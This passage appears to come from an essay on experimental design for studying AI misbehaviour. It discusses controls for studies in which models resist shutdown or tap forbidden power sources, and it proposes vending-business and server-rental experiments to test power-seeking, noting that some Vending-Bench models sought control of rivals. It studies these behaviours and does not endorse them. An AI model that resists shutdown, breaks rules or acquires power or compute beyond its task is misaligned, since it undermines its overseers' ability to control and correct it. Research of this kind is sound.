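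Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story. For example, a model might waver between two desserts after receiving contradictory advice about them. If models waver just as often between finishing a task and shutting down, the contradiction may explain both results. The equivalent test for the grid that powers hospitals would use a forbidden power source that harms nobody. If models tapped both sources equally often, they would probably be ignoring the rule without weighing the harm.

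Summerfield and colleagues argue that the size of a risk is no reason to lower the standard of evidence for it, even if such caution might seem dangerous when the possible harm is great, and that weak claims damage the field's credibility. They accept that researchers may sometimes have to publish before they have run every control, because models improve within months.

An experiment on whether AI models seek power when they are free to act would need to vary the threat and the goal separately. Researchers could tell half of the models running a vending business to earn as much as possible, and the other half to earn $2,000, with no credit for anything beyond that. In each group, half would also read emails about a plan to replace them. If the constraint-only view is right, only the models facing replacement should try to control rivals. If the convergence view is right, unthreatened models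 with the open-ended goal should also try, and unthreatened models that have reached their $2,000 target should do so less often.

Vending-Bench already tests unthreatened models with an open-ended goal, and some of them do seek control. A harder case is a model that has real means of gaining power but no assigned goal. Neither existing experiment tests this, because Szeider's models were free to choose what to do but lacked the means, while Andon Labs told its models to use the means they had. Repeating Szeider's experiment with a funded account and permission to rent servers would test this case. The researchers would have to measure how much computing power the model acquired and how much of it served any project the model had chosen.
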